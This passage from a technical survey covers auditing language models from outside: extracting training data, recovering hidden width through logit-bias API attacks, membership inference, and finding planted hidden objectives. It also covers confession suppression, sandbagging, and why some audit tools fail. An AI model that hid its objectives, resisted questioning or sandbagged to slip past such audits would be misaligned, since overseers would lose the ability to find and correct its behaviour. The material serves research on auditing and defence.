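which means that at least half the text was English. Thousands of merges give thousands of such inequalities, and together they can narrow the answer considerably. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English. But developers can train a tokeniser on different data from the model, and can reuse it for years.

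A reused tokenizer is a possible clue to a shared base model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) sent twelve short texts to several commercial models and compared the token counts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave identical counts, as did Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They suggest the simplest explanation is that each company further trained a single base model of its own, but note that a company can also pretrain a new model with an old vocabulary. For Astra, the simplest explanation conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it did not make the model by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one.

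Memorised text gives more direct evidence about the data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 such passages, which they confirmed by matching them against text from the web. Such passages show that particular text was in the data, but they are a poor guide to the proportions of different kinds of text, because models memorise some kinds much more readily than others. They also don't show at which stage of training the model learned the text. Auditors can use statistical tests to look for records that a model does not reproduce, but these tests depend on further guesses about the recipe.

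### Architecture through an API

An auditor with the weights can read most of the architecture from the shapes of the weight matrices. An auditor with only API access can sometimes find one part of it, the hidden width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token internally. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed how to do this.

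To choose the next token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The last layer does this by

z = Wh,

where h is a list of d internal values, W is a matrix with one row per token, and z contains the logits. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every z is a combination of the d columns of W. If d is 4,096, all possible logit vectors lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. The auditor sends more than d different prompts, puts the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix, and computes its rank. In practice, small numerical errors make the matrix look full rank, so the auditor looks for the point at which the singular values drop sharply. That point gives d.

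APIs rarely return all the logits, but some have returned the log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens and also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. An auditor could combine the two features. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the visible list, next to the token that was likeliest anyway, which can serve as a reference. Then

log pᵢ − log p_ref = zᵢ + B − z_ref,

because the number that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels. Subtracting B leaves the difference between the two logits, and repeating this for every token recovers the whole vector up to a constant.

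Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older ada and babbage models. They also recovered GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but did not publish it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated it at about 4,096. Width alone is a poor guide to a model's size, since Llama-2-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B both have a width of 4,096, but Mixtral has almost seven times as many parameters. The method also gives no information about the training data or rewards.

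OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. A provider can make the attack much more expensive by not letting customers' token biases affect the probabilities it returns, or by returning only text. An auditor can still carry it out by varying the bias and seeing at what point the model picks a different token. A provider can prevent this by returning only text and also removing the bias feature. These measures protect commercial secrets, but they also prevent an outside auditor from checking what a company says about its architecture.

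### Telling SFT, preference optimisation and RL apart

The evidence that different post-training methods leave recognisable traces is thin. The most relevant study is Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, which examines two unwanted behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each behaviour, they look for a small set of hidden units whose activity predicts it, then find the few directions that capture most of the variation in that activity. To see whether training has moved these directions, they compute

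overlap = (1/r) ‖UₐᵀU_b‖²,

where the columns of Uₐ and U_b are the r directions before and after training, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. With one direction each and an angle of 60° between them, it is cos² 60° = 0.25.

In controlled training runs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the directions substantially. Reward-based training mostly left them in place and instead changed how often the model entered the states linked to the behaviour, or how strongly those states affected its output.

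An auditor would have to infer the method from the size of the movement, which is much less reliable than predicting the size from the method. A small movement could come from RL or from a short round of SFT. If the developer used both and released only the final model, the auditor would see only their combined effect. Measuring the movement also requires the earlier checkpoint. Inferring the method from the model's outputs may be no easier, since Li found almost no difference in mathematics scores between DPO and its variants.

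For a more convincing test, researchers would train many models with each method, vary the data and the amount of training, and check whether a classifier could identify the method used on a base model excluded from the classifier's training data. The last condition matters because the classifiers for differential privacy did much worse on an unfamiliar architecture.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

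In autumn 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks did by reading their raw weights. For instance, it named the game a network played without running the network. An auditor might hope to ask such a model how another model was trained.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained image networks with about 125,000 parameters and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on their weights, given as plain text with no tools or dataset names. Ahmed warns that a correct answer may come from prior knowledge. Opus 5.5 was good at local arithmetic. For networks stopped after three updates, it inferred the number of updates from batch normalisation's running averages. By default, each update retains 90% of the old value, so a starting value of 1 shrinks to 0.9³ = 0.729 after three. Large language models normally use types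 of normalisation that store no such averages, so this clue would be missing.

It was much less reliable at identifying the training data. It correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook Japanese characters for MNIST digits with 80% to 85% confidence. It also identified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of CIFAR-10 animals.

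Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which left its accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 correctly found that four outputs, which were now the vehicles, formed a separate group. But it named the classes according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. When the weights were shuffled at random, it still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and on one model, so they don't establish an error rate. They do suggest that an auditor could easily check an answer by reordering the outputs or shuffling the weights and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

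Goworek and colleagues found a similar pattern with Astra. Astra identified the four networks from the MIT study in every run, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using them. On three new games that the researchers designed, it recovered the board layout but mostly missed the rules, and it often named a familiar game instead. Network size is another obstacle. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

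Results on language models are mixed. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which 270-million-parameter Gemma model was sycophantic. It succeeded on all three pairs of models when it could use a tool to inspect attention. Goworek and colleagues report that Astra could often pick out a small language model trained on poisoned data, but never described the malicious behaviour.

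### What researchers have recovered so far

| Ingredient | Status | Best evidence | What the auditor must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, from weights | Recoverable | Shapes of the weight matrices | The weights |
| Hidden width, through an API | Recoverable where the API allows it | Older OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo | Token probabilities or control over token bias, and usually both |
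| Frozen layers and use of LoRA | Recoverable unless later training hides them | Difference between two sets of weights | The starting checkpoint |
| Optimiser, activation function and initialisation | Partly recoverable | Small image networks (Eilertsen and colleagues; Schürholt and colleagues) | Thousands of similar networks with known settings |
| Use of differential privacy | Partly recoverable | Over 99% on familiar small networks, 71–85% on a new architecture (Jiménez López and colleagues) | Thousands of networks trained with and without it |
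| Fine-tuning mixture | Partly recoverable | Errors of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2 Small (Huang and colleagues) | The starting checkpoint, the list of domains and samples from the source |
| Languages and code in the tokeniser's data | Partly recoverable | Commercial tokenisers, including GPT-4o's | The merge list and sample texts |
| Individual training passages | Partly recoverable | Memorised text from ChatGPT | Prompts that trigger recitation, and a copy of the text to match |
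| Complete fine-tuning dataset | Not shown | Useful substitutes for models of up to 3 billion parameters (Morris and colleagues) | The starting checkpoint and suitable candidate texts |
| Batch size | Not shown | Poor predictions even on small image networks (Eilertsen and colleagues) | Thousands of similar networks |
| Post-training methods and their order | Not shown for a model with an unknown history | Differences between known checkpoints (Wang and colleagues) | Checkpoints from before and after each stage |

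## What happens to training-data tests when the recipe is guessed wrong?

Models reproduce little of what they were trained on verbatim, so an auditor usually needs a statistical test to judge whether a particular record, such as a news article or a patient's file, was in the training data. These tests are called membership inference. Many of the strongest use shadow models, which the auditor tries to train in the same way as the target.

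### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

The simplest test needs no shadow models. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the auditor counts every record with a loss below some threshold as a member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where membership should have been most likely. Some images are so easy that a network has a low loss on them without having trained on them.

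Shadow models correct for this by measuring how hard each record is. The auditor trains many models on random samples of similar data, arranged so that half the models see the record and half do not. This gives two sets of losses on the record. The auditor fits a normal curve to each, with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, and compares the target's loss ℓ with both:

Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²).

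Here N is the height of the normal curve at ℓ. A likelihood ratio Λ above 1 is evidence of membership, though an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations would set a much higher threshold. Real losses do not fit a normal curve well, so LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' version of the test, replaces the loss with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A variant that needs less compute trains only models that have not seen the record and measures how unusual the target's result would be for a non-member.

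Carlini and colleagues judge a test by the share of members it finds (the true positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members. With 256 shadow models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10, while the simple loss test found none. On a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia text, LiRA found 1.4% of the members.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high when members are rare. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. At the CIFAR-10 rates, LiRA would flag 84 of the members and 99 of the non-members, so more than half of the flagged records would be false positives.

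### How a wrong shadow distribution reverses the verdict

The two curves describe the target only if the shadow models went through much the same training. Suppose that models trained like the target have an average loss of 2.0 on a record they have seen and 2.6 on the same record if they have not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The target's loss is 2.2, so

Λ = exp(−0.2² / (2 × 0.2²)) / exp(−0.4² / (2 × 0.2²)) = exp(−0.5) / exp(−2) ≈ 4.5,

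and the evidence favours membership. Now suppose that the auditor does not know how much data the developer used, and trains the shadow models on more text of this kind. That lowers both averages by 0.4. The target's loss of 2.2 is now exactly what the auditor expects of a model that never saw the record, and Λ falls to about 0.011.

| Shadow models | Average loss, record seen | Average loss, record not seen | Target's loss | Λ | Verdict |
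|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained like the target | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | Member |
| Losses 0.4 too low | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.011 | Non-member |
| Trained like the target | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.011 | Non-member |
| Losses 0.4 too high | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | Member |

The last two rows show the opposite mistake for another record, on which the target's loss is 2.6. When the shadow models have learned too little, this ordinary loss looks suspiciously low, and the auditor accuses the developer of training on a record it probably never used.

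Training more shadow models with the same wrong recipe would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Testing the target on similar records known to be outside its training data would help more. If its losses on those records were consistently above or below what the shadow models predict for unseen records, the auditor would know that the recipes differ.

### What wrong guesses cost

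Most experiments on mismatched shadow models were done between 2021 and 2023 on small image classifiers. They are now dated, since nobody outside a large company could train dozens of copies of a commercial language model, but they varied one part of the training recipe at a time.

Carlini and colleagues varied the architecture, the optimiser and the data augmentation, training 64 shadow models for each guess. The optimiser hardly mattered, and a similar architecture, such as a slightly narrower version of the same network, worked almost as well as the correct one. In a separate test on publicly available CIFAR-10 models, using the wrong size of ResNet for the shadow models lowered the true positive rate from 5% to 4%. Augmentation mattered most. A network trained on shifted and mirrored images fits each original less closely, so shadow models trained without the same augmentation give a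 wrong estimate of how closely the network fits images it was trained on. For language models, the closest equivalent may be a developer rephrasing its texts before training, though Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that architecture could matter more. With four shadow models per target, a wrong guess within the same family of networks again weakened LiRA very little, but a guess from a different family could weaken it a great deal. LiRA did worst when the shadow models were simpler than the target. An outside auditor is likely to face this situation, because they can seldom afford shadow models as large as a commercial model.

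Their own test avoids the problem because it needs no shadow models. The auditor collects records known to be outside the training data (non-members), measures the target's confidence on each, and trains one model to predict, for any record, a confidence level that only a small share α of non-members would exceed. The test flags a record as training data if the target's confidence is above that level. Its false positive rate is α by design, whatever the target's architecture.

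The results depended on how much data was available. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, 99.6% of the flagged images were members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, the figure was 64%, compared with 94% for LiRA. The auditor doesn't have to guess the architecture, but the guarantee about false positives assumes that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the records under test.

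When Carlini and colleagues trained a target model on CIFAR-10 and shadow models on ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, the test's true positive rate at low false positive rates fell, but its AUC rose considerably. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not explain the rise. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the wrong data had improved the test. The results did not change when the shadow models used different images from the same distribution as the target's, so an auditor needs the right kind of data but not the developer's own copy.

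In practice an auditor is likely to guess several parts of the recipe wrong at once. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, using Cora, a network of about 3,000 scientific papers linked by citations. The target, a small graph neural network that classifies each paper partly by its neighbours, was trained on 35% of the papers. The shadow models had a different architecture and optimiser and were trained on 50%. Every test lost at least 10 points of AUC on a scale of 100. LiRA lost 20 points, down from about 82 with matched shadow models, and at low false positive rates it did worse than some much cruder tests.

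The researchers' own test, BASE, held up better. It compares the target's loss with an average over the shadow models,

score = −ℓ − log( (1/K) Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ) ),

where ℓₖ is the loss of the k-th of K shadow models. Unlike LiRA, it does not estimate a separate spread for each record, which is hard to do with eight shadow models even when they match the target. That may explain part of the difference. A single test on a small citation network is weak evidence about language models, but it does suggest that auditors should not assume that several small mismatches will remain harmless together.

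### Why one study found that mismatch hardly mattered

In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that auditors and attackers do not need matching data or architectures. They tested image classifiers with an attack that uses a model's three highest class probabilities. When the target was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack was 96.0% accurate with matching shadow data and 95.8% accurate with shadow data made up of photographs of places. In another test, changing the shadow model's architecture lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 94.7%.

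The targets in these experiments had memorised their training data to an unusual degree. The CIFAR-100 models had learned from only 10,000 images, without augmentation. They classified every training image correctly but only 32.5% of new ones. With such a model, an auditor could ignore shadow models entirely and count an image as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. That would be right for all the members and for the 67.5% of non-members that the model gets wrong, so with equal numbers of each the accuracy would be

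(1 + 0.675) / 2 ≈ 0.84,

which is also what He and colleagues measured for this crude test. When members and non-members are this far apart, a badly placed threshold still separates them.

The two papers also measure success differently. Carlini and colleagues count the members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while He and colleagues report average accuracy. Average accuracy may barely change even when the most confident accusations become unreliable, and an auditor relies on those to accuse a developer of using a particular record. Augmentation also made the attacks by He and colleagues much less successful, so the two sets of results are consistent. Mismatch does little harm when a model has badly overfitted, but large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times.

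### When training did not make the text more likely

All these tests depend on training having made the model more confident about its training records. Pretraining and SFT do this by design, but an auditor cannot assume that other losses do.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of a better answer and a worse one, each measured relative to the reference model. If training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 1 and that of the worse answer by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss falls, even though both answers have become less likely. A test that uses raised probability as the sign of training data would wrongly classify the better answer as text the model had never seen.

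In RL the mismatch is more basic. GRPO favours whichever of the model's own answers score above the average for the prompt, so the training data may contain no written answers. The loss also does not reward the model for predicting the words of the prompt, so any change in their probability is a side effect.

In *WILDTRACE*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) measured how much this matters using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public. They ran SFT on 2.15 million question-answer pairs, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs and GRPO on 170,000 prompts, each time starting from the Olmo checkpoint that precedes that stage. For every stage, they held back 250 examples each in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general questions. They checked whether 13 published tests could distinguish these held-out examples from 250 examples per subject that the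 model had trained on.

For SFT, the tests scored the question and its answer, and for DPO, the question and the preferred answer. For GRPO, tests based on the probability of the input could score only the prompt, while others used answers the model generated. The researchers counted a GRPO prompt as a member of the training data only if its sampled answers had earned different rewards, since GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward.

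| Average AUC over the four subjects | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ (looks at the least expected tokens) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%, compared with the checkpoint from before the stage | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique (designed for RL data) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With 250 examples in each group, an AUC for a single subject can easily differ from 0.5 by 0.05 by chance. The results for DPO and GRPO are therefore about what guessing would produce, even with the right earlier checkpoint. PREMIA, a test designed for preference data, averaged at most 0.525 on the DPO model. Detection was possible for SFT data but far from reliable. At a false positive rate of 5%, Min-K%++ found about a quarter of the SFT examples.

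Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stages differ because of their training objectives, which fits the formulas above. But the experiment does not isolate this cause. SFT also went through its data twice, compared with once for DPO, and its learning rate was 80 times that of DPO and GRPO. With fewer passes or a lower learning rate, SFT might have been nearly as hard to detect as the other two.

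The amount of data matters too. When the researchers ran SFT on 20,000 examples, a test based on the model's uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.927. With a million examples, including the same members, it fell to 0.517. Many published tests look good because their designers tried them on small datasets that the model had seen several times. The low scores do not seem to be specific to Olmo. No test the researchers tried averaged above 0.534 on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models, whose data is public.

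Using the wrong reference model did little harm here. On the model trained with a million SFT examples, the perplexity test had an average AUC of 0.62 without a reference, 0.70 with the true base model, and 0.74 with the unrelated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For this purpose the reference mainly shows how hard a text is for language models in general, and an unrelated model can do that well. Recovering a reward or a teacher is different, because the auditor has to subtract what the model had learned before the stage under study.

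Traces of SFT can survive later training. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples per stage, the AUC for the SFT examples was 0.857 after SFT, 0.849 after DPO and 0.844 after RL. An auditor with only the final model might therefore detect exam questions that the developer used for SFT, but miss the same questions if the developer used them as RL prompts. Missing them matters just as much for an audit, because practising on the questions could raise the exam score without making their text more probable. If the auditor does not know which stages the developer used, a negative result is not evidence that the questions were absent.

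### Non-members that differ in date or style

To measure how well a test works on a real model, an auditor needs some records that were in the training data and some that were not. A common shortcut is to treat pages from before the model's training cutoff as members and later pages as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, does this with Wikipedia. But the later pages mention later dates and events, so a test can use these to distinguish the two groups without detecting membership.

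Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a model trained with 10,000 SFT examples. The perplexity test separated mathematics problems in the training data from unseen mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.718. When they replaced the unseen problems with unseen general questions, the AUC rose to 0.968. They then compared unseen mathematics problems with unseen general questions. Neither set was in the training data, but the AUC was still 0.949 because one kind of text was more predictable to the model than the other.

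Auditors can make the same mistake when they set a test's threshold. The researchers used 50 known members and 50 known non-members to set each test's threshold for classifying coding examples. Six tests averaged 70% accuracy when those known examples were also code, but only 59% when they were mathematics, and the perplexity test was then barely better than guessing.

An auditor can check for this trap without using the model by training an ordinary text classifier, such as one that counts words, to separate the supposed members from the supposed non-members. If the classifier succeeds, the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the model, and a high AUC from a membership test is weak evidence of membership. On WildTrace's own examples, the best of nine such classifiers averaged 0.52 to 0.53, because the researchers had drawn both groups at random from the same data before training. Only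 someone who controls the training or has the developer's cooperation can draw the groups this way.

### Correcting for the difference with zero-run auditing

Zero-run privacy auditing aims to estimate how much a model reveals about its training data in general, using whatever records are available and without requiring a training run. The usual measure is the ε of differential privacy. A training process is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a larger ε permits more leakage.

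If a developer flips a fair coin for each test record to decide whether to train on it, the odds of membership are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the model. Looking at the model can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 1. If 90% of an auditor's guesses that a record is a member are right, the odds are 9 to 1, so ε must be at least log 9, or about 2.2, ignoring sampling error.

Without coin flips, the odds may be uneven from the start. Let e(x) be the probability that a record with features x, such as its date, source and style, was in the training data. The auditor can estimate it with a text classifier that never sees the model. One way to correct the audit then uses the bound

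odds of membership after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

If the features alone make membership 80% likely, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the same 90% success rate shows only that ε is at least log(9/4), or about 0.8. If the classifier alone reaches 90%, the model adds no information and the audit finds no leakage.

The correction depends on assumptions that an outside auditor can rarely verify:

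- The auditor must know for certain that some records were in the training data and others were not. Passages that the model recites are a poor choice of members, because the auditor has found them precisely through the model's leakage.
- The features must capture everything that affected both the selection of records and how predictable they are. If the developer filtered out badly written pages and the classifier misses this, the audit will count the difference in quality as leakage.
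- Records of every kind must have had some chance of being included and some chance of being left out. When every non-member is newer than every member, the date settles membership, e(x) is 0 or 1, and no correction can separate the effect of training from that of the date.
- Once the auditor has accounted for the features, the inclusion of one record must not depend on that of another. Developers often include or exclude whole websites, which breaks this assumption.

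An auditor who meets these conditions can put a lower bound on a model's overall leakage without knowing its architecture, optimiser or loss. A low bound doesn't mean the model is private, because a different test might find more leakage. The bound also doesn't show whether one disputed article was in the training data, since ε describes the training process as a whole.

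## Does the way a hidden behaviour was trained in affect whether an audit finds it?

Membership tests can fail when the auditor trains shadow models with the wrong recipe, and searches for hidden behaviour have a similar weakness. Nobody has a full list of the hidden behaviours a commercial model might have, so researchers measure their search methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. An auditor who uses these methods on an unfamiliar model assumes they work about as well there, although its developer may have trained it quite differently.

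### The 2025 blind auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic gave a version of Claude a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to please reward models, even where people would prefer a different answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model was taught 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing the biases, then used SFT and RL to train it to exploit them and conceal its objective.

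Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only API access and failed. The extra access clearly helped, but no team had the weights without the data or the data without the weights, so we can't separate their effects. The game therefore doesn't establish how well an auditor with the weights but no training data would do.

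In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to finding the objective, but an auditor without the data could not run those searches. The success rates may also be too high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents.

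In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced the later SFT and RL with DPO. They then tried two techniques that had worked on the original model. The first has the model write the user's next message, because the original had learned to hide the objective only when speaking as the assistant. The second has the model continue a third-person description of the assistant. On the original, these techniques revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the replication, both worked until the last stage of training, which taught the model to resist questioning, but almost never worked afterwards.

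The base model was also different, so the training method may not fully explain the result. The objective still left a trace inside the model. One feature in a publicly available sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can often interpret, became active when the model exploited a bias. Nobody tested whether an auditor would have noticed this feature.

### AuditBench

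To measure the effect of training properly, researchers have to plant the same behaviours in several ways. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which makes 56 models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

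The two ways of planting a behaviour were:

- **Example conversations.** The model learns to imitate 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and starts to act as they describe.

At this point many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used an automated questioner to collect confessions and a language model to rewrite each one without the admission. In the SFT version, the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies, and in the KTO version they also learned from the original confessions, marked as bad answers. Both versions included some conversations that showed the behaviour, so even the document-trained models had seen examples of it by the end. KTO suppressed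 confessions better than SFT, and document-trained models still confessed more than conversation-trained ones.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could set the target's system prompt and converse with it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 setups, one with chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten was right.

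Averaged across the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT against confession, and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. The agent and the hidden behaviours were the same in both groups, so the change in training cut the success rate by more than half. On the conversation-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

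### Which tools helped, and on which models

The three best tools were all black-box. They use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, run them through the target and return the results. One has the target continue raw text with no chat formatting, and the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall with it. The others have the target write the user's messages (53.2%) or continue a reply whose opening words the tool has chosen (51.6%). With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it had to write the inputs for these techniques itself, it did no better than with plain chat.

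The advantage of the black-box tools also depended on the training. On document-trained models, raw-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from raw text. The black-box tools helped much less on conversation-trained models, and most of the benefit disappeared after KTO.

The five white-box tools improved on plain chat for only one of the four groups:

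| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average result with white-box tools, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Whether a researcher would recommend these tools depends on which models they tested, since the results favour using the tools on the first group but not on the last. The averages also hide some large gains. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8, after features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy, and with raw-text continuation it found the behaviour in 15.

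An agent with an extra tool can do worse than one without it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. One alters the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent's success rate with this tool was 22.3%.

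The agent also misread good evidence. Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many scenarios, explicitly described in its summaries how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. A better agent might interpret some of this evidence correctly, so the success rates depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

### Ruling out differences in strength

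The document-trained models might have been easier to audit because they showed their behaviours more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that AuditBench did not match its models on this. They used seven methods to train 61 small models of about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

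The training method still greatly affected how easily white-box tools could detect a behaviour. No simple correction would fix this, because the methods that made one behaviour easy to find often did not do so for another, or for the same behaviour in a different base model. The submarine habit was generally harder to detect with these tools when it was trained in using synthetic examples instead of ones drawn from existing data. Changing the order of the examples had little effect, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be noise from training.

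These experiments show that two models can behave similarly but differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. They don't show how much of AuditBench's gap came from the strength of the behaviours, because they used very small models and tested only white-box tools.

### What a clean audit is worth

A tool's success rate on models trained one way therefore says little about its success rate on models trained another way. This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Let s be the probability that the audit finds a hidden behaviour if there is one (its power), and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour after a clean audit is

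P(hidden | clean) = P(hidden) (1 − s) / [ P(hidden) (1 − s) + 1 − P(hidden) ].

Suppose that the auditor starts with a 10% probability of a hidden behaviour. With AuditBench's higher average success rate, a clean audit lowers this to

0.1 × 0.487 / (0.1 × 0.487 + 0.9) ≈ 5.1%,

and with the lower one to

0.1 × 0.778 / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 8.0%.

In the second case, the audit has barely changed the auditor's estimate. An auditor who doesn't know how the target was trained might give the two recipes equal weight. The average power is then about 37%, and the probability after a clean audit is 6.6%. But the target may have been trained with a different recipe, and the audit's power against it could be lower than against either of these.

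The worst mistake is to use an estimate of power from models trained with a different recipe from the target's. An auditor who had tested raw-text continuation only on document-trained models with SFT would take the method's power to be 86.6% and report a remaining risk of 1.5%. If the method's power on the target were only 22.2%, the remaining risk would be more than five times as high.

Repeating the audit helps less when the agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time, and it doesn't help at all with a behaviour that the agent always misses. If five runs were independent and each had a power of 22.2%, they would all miss a hidden behaviour with probability 0.778⁵ ≈ 0.285, and five clean runs would lower the risk to about 3.1%. But an average power of 22.2% can combine behaviours that the agent nearly always finds with others that it almost never does. With plain chat, for instance,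 the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17.

Assuming no false alarms is also generous to the audit. AuditBench cannot test this assumption, because all its models have a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. If an audit flagged 22.2% of harmful models and 30% of harmless ones, a clean result would slightly raise the estimated risk, from 10% to 11%, because harmful models would be more likely to pass.

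### Audits that included harmless models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests and three were benign, though some of the benign ones had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. It was not allowed to investigate which models the five came from, and its only reference was a weaker model that it knew to be benign.

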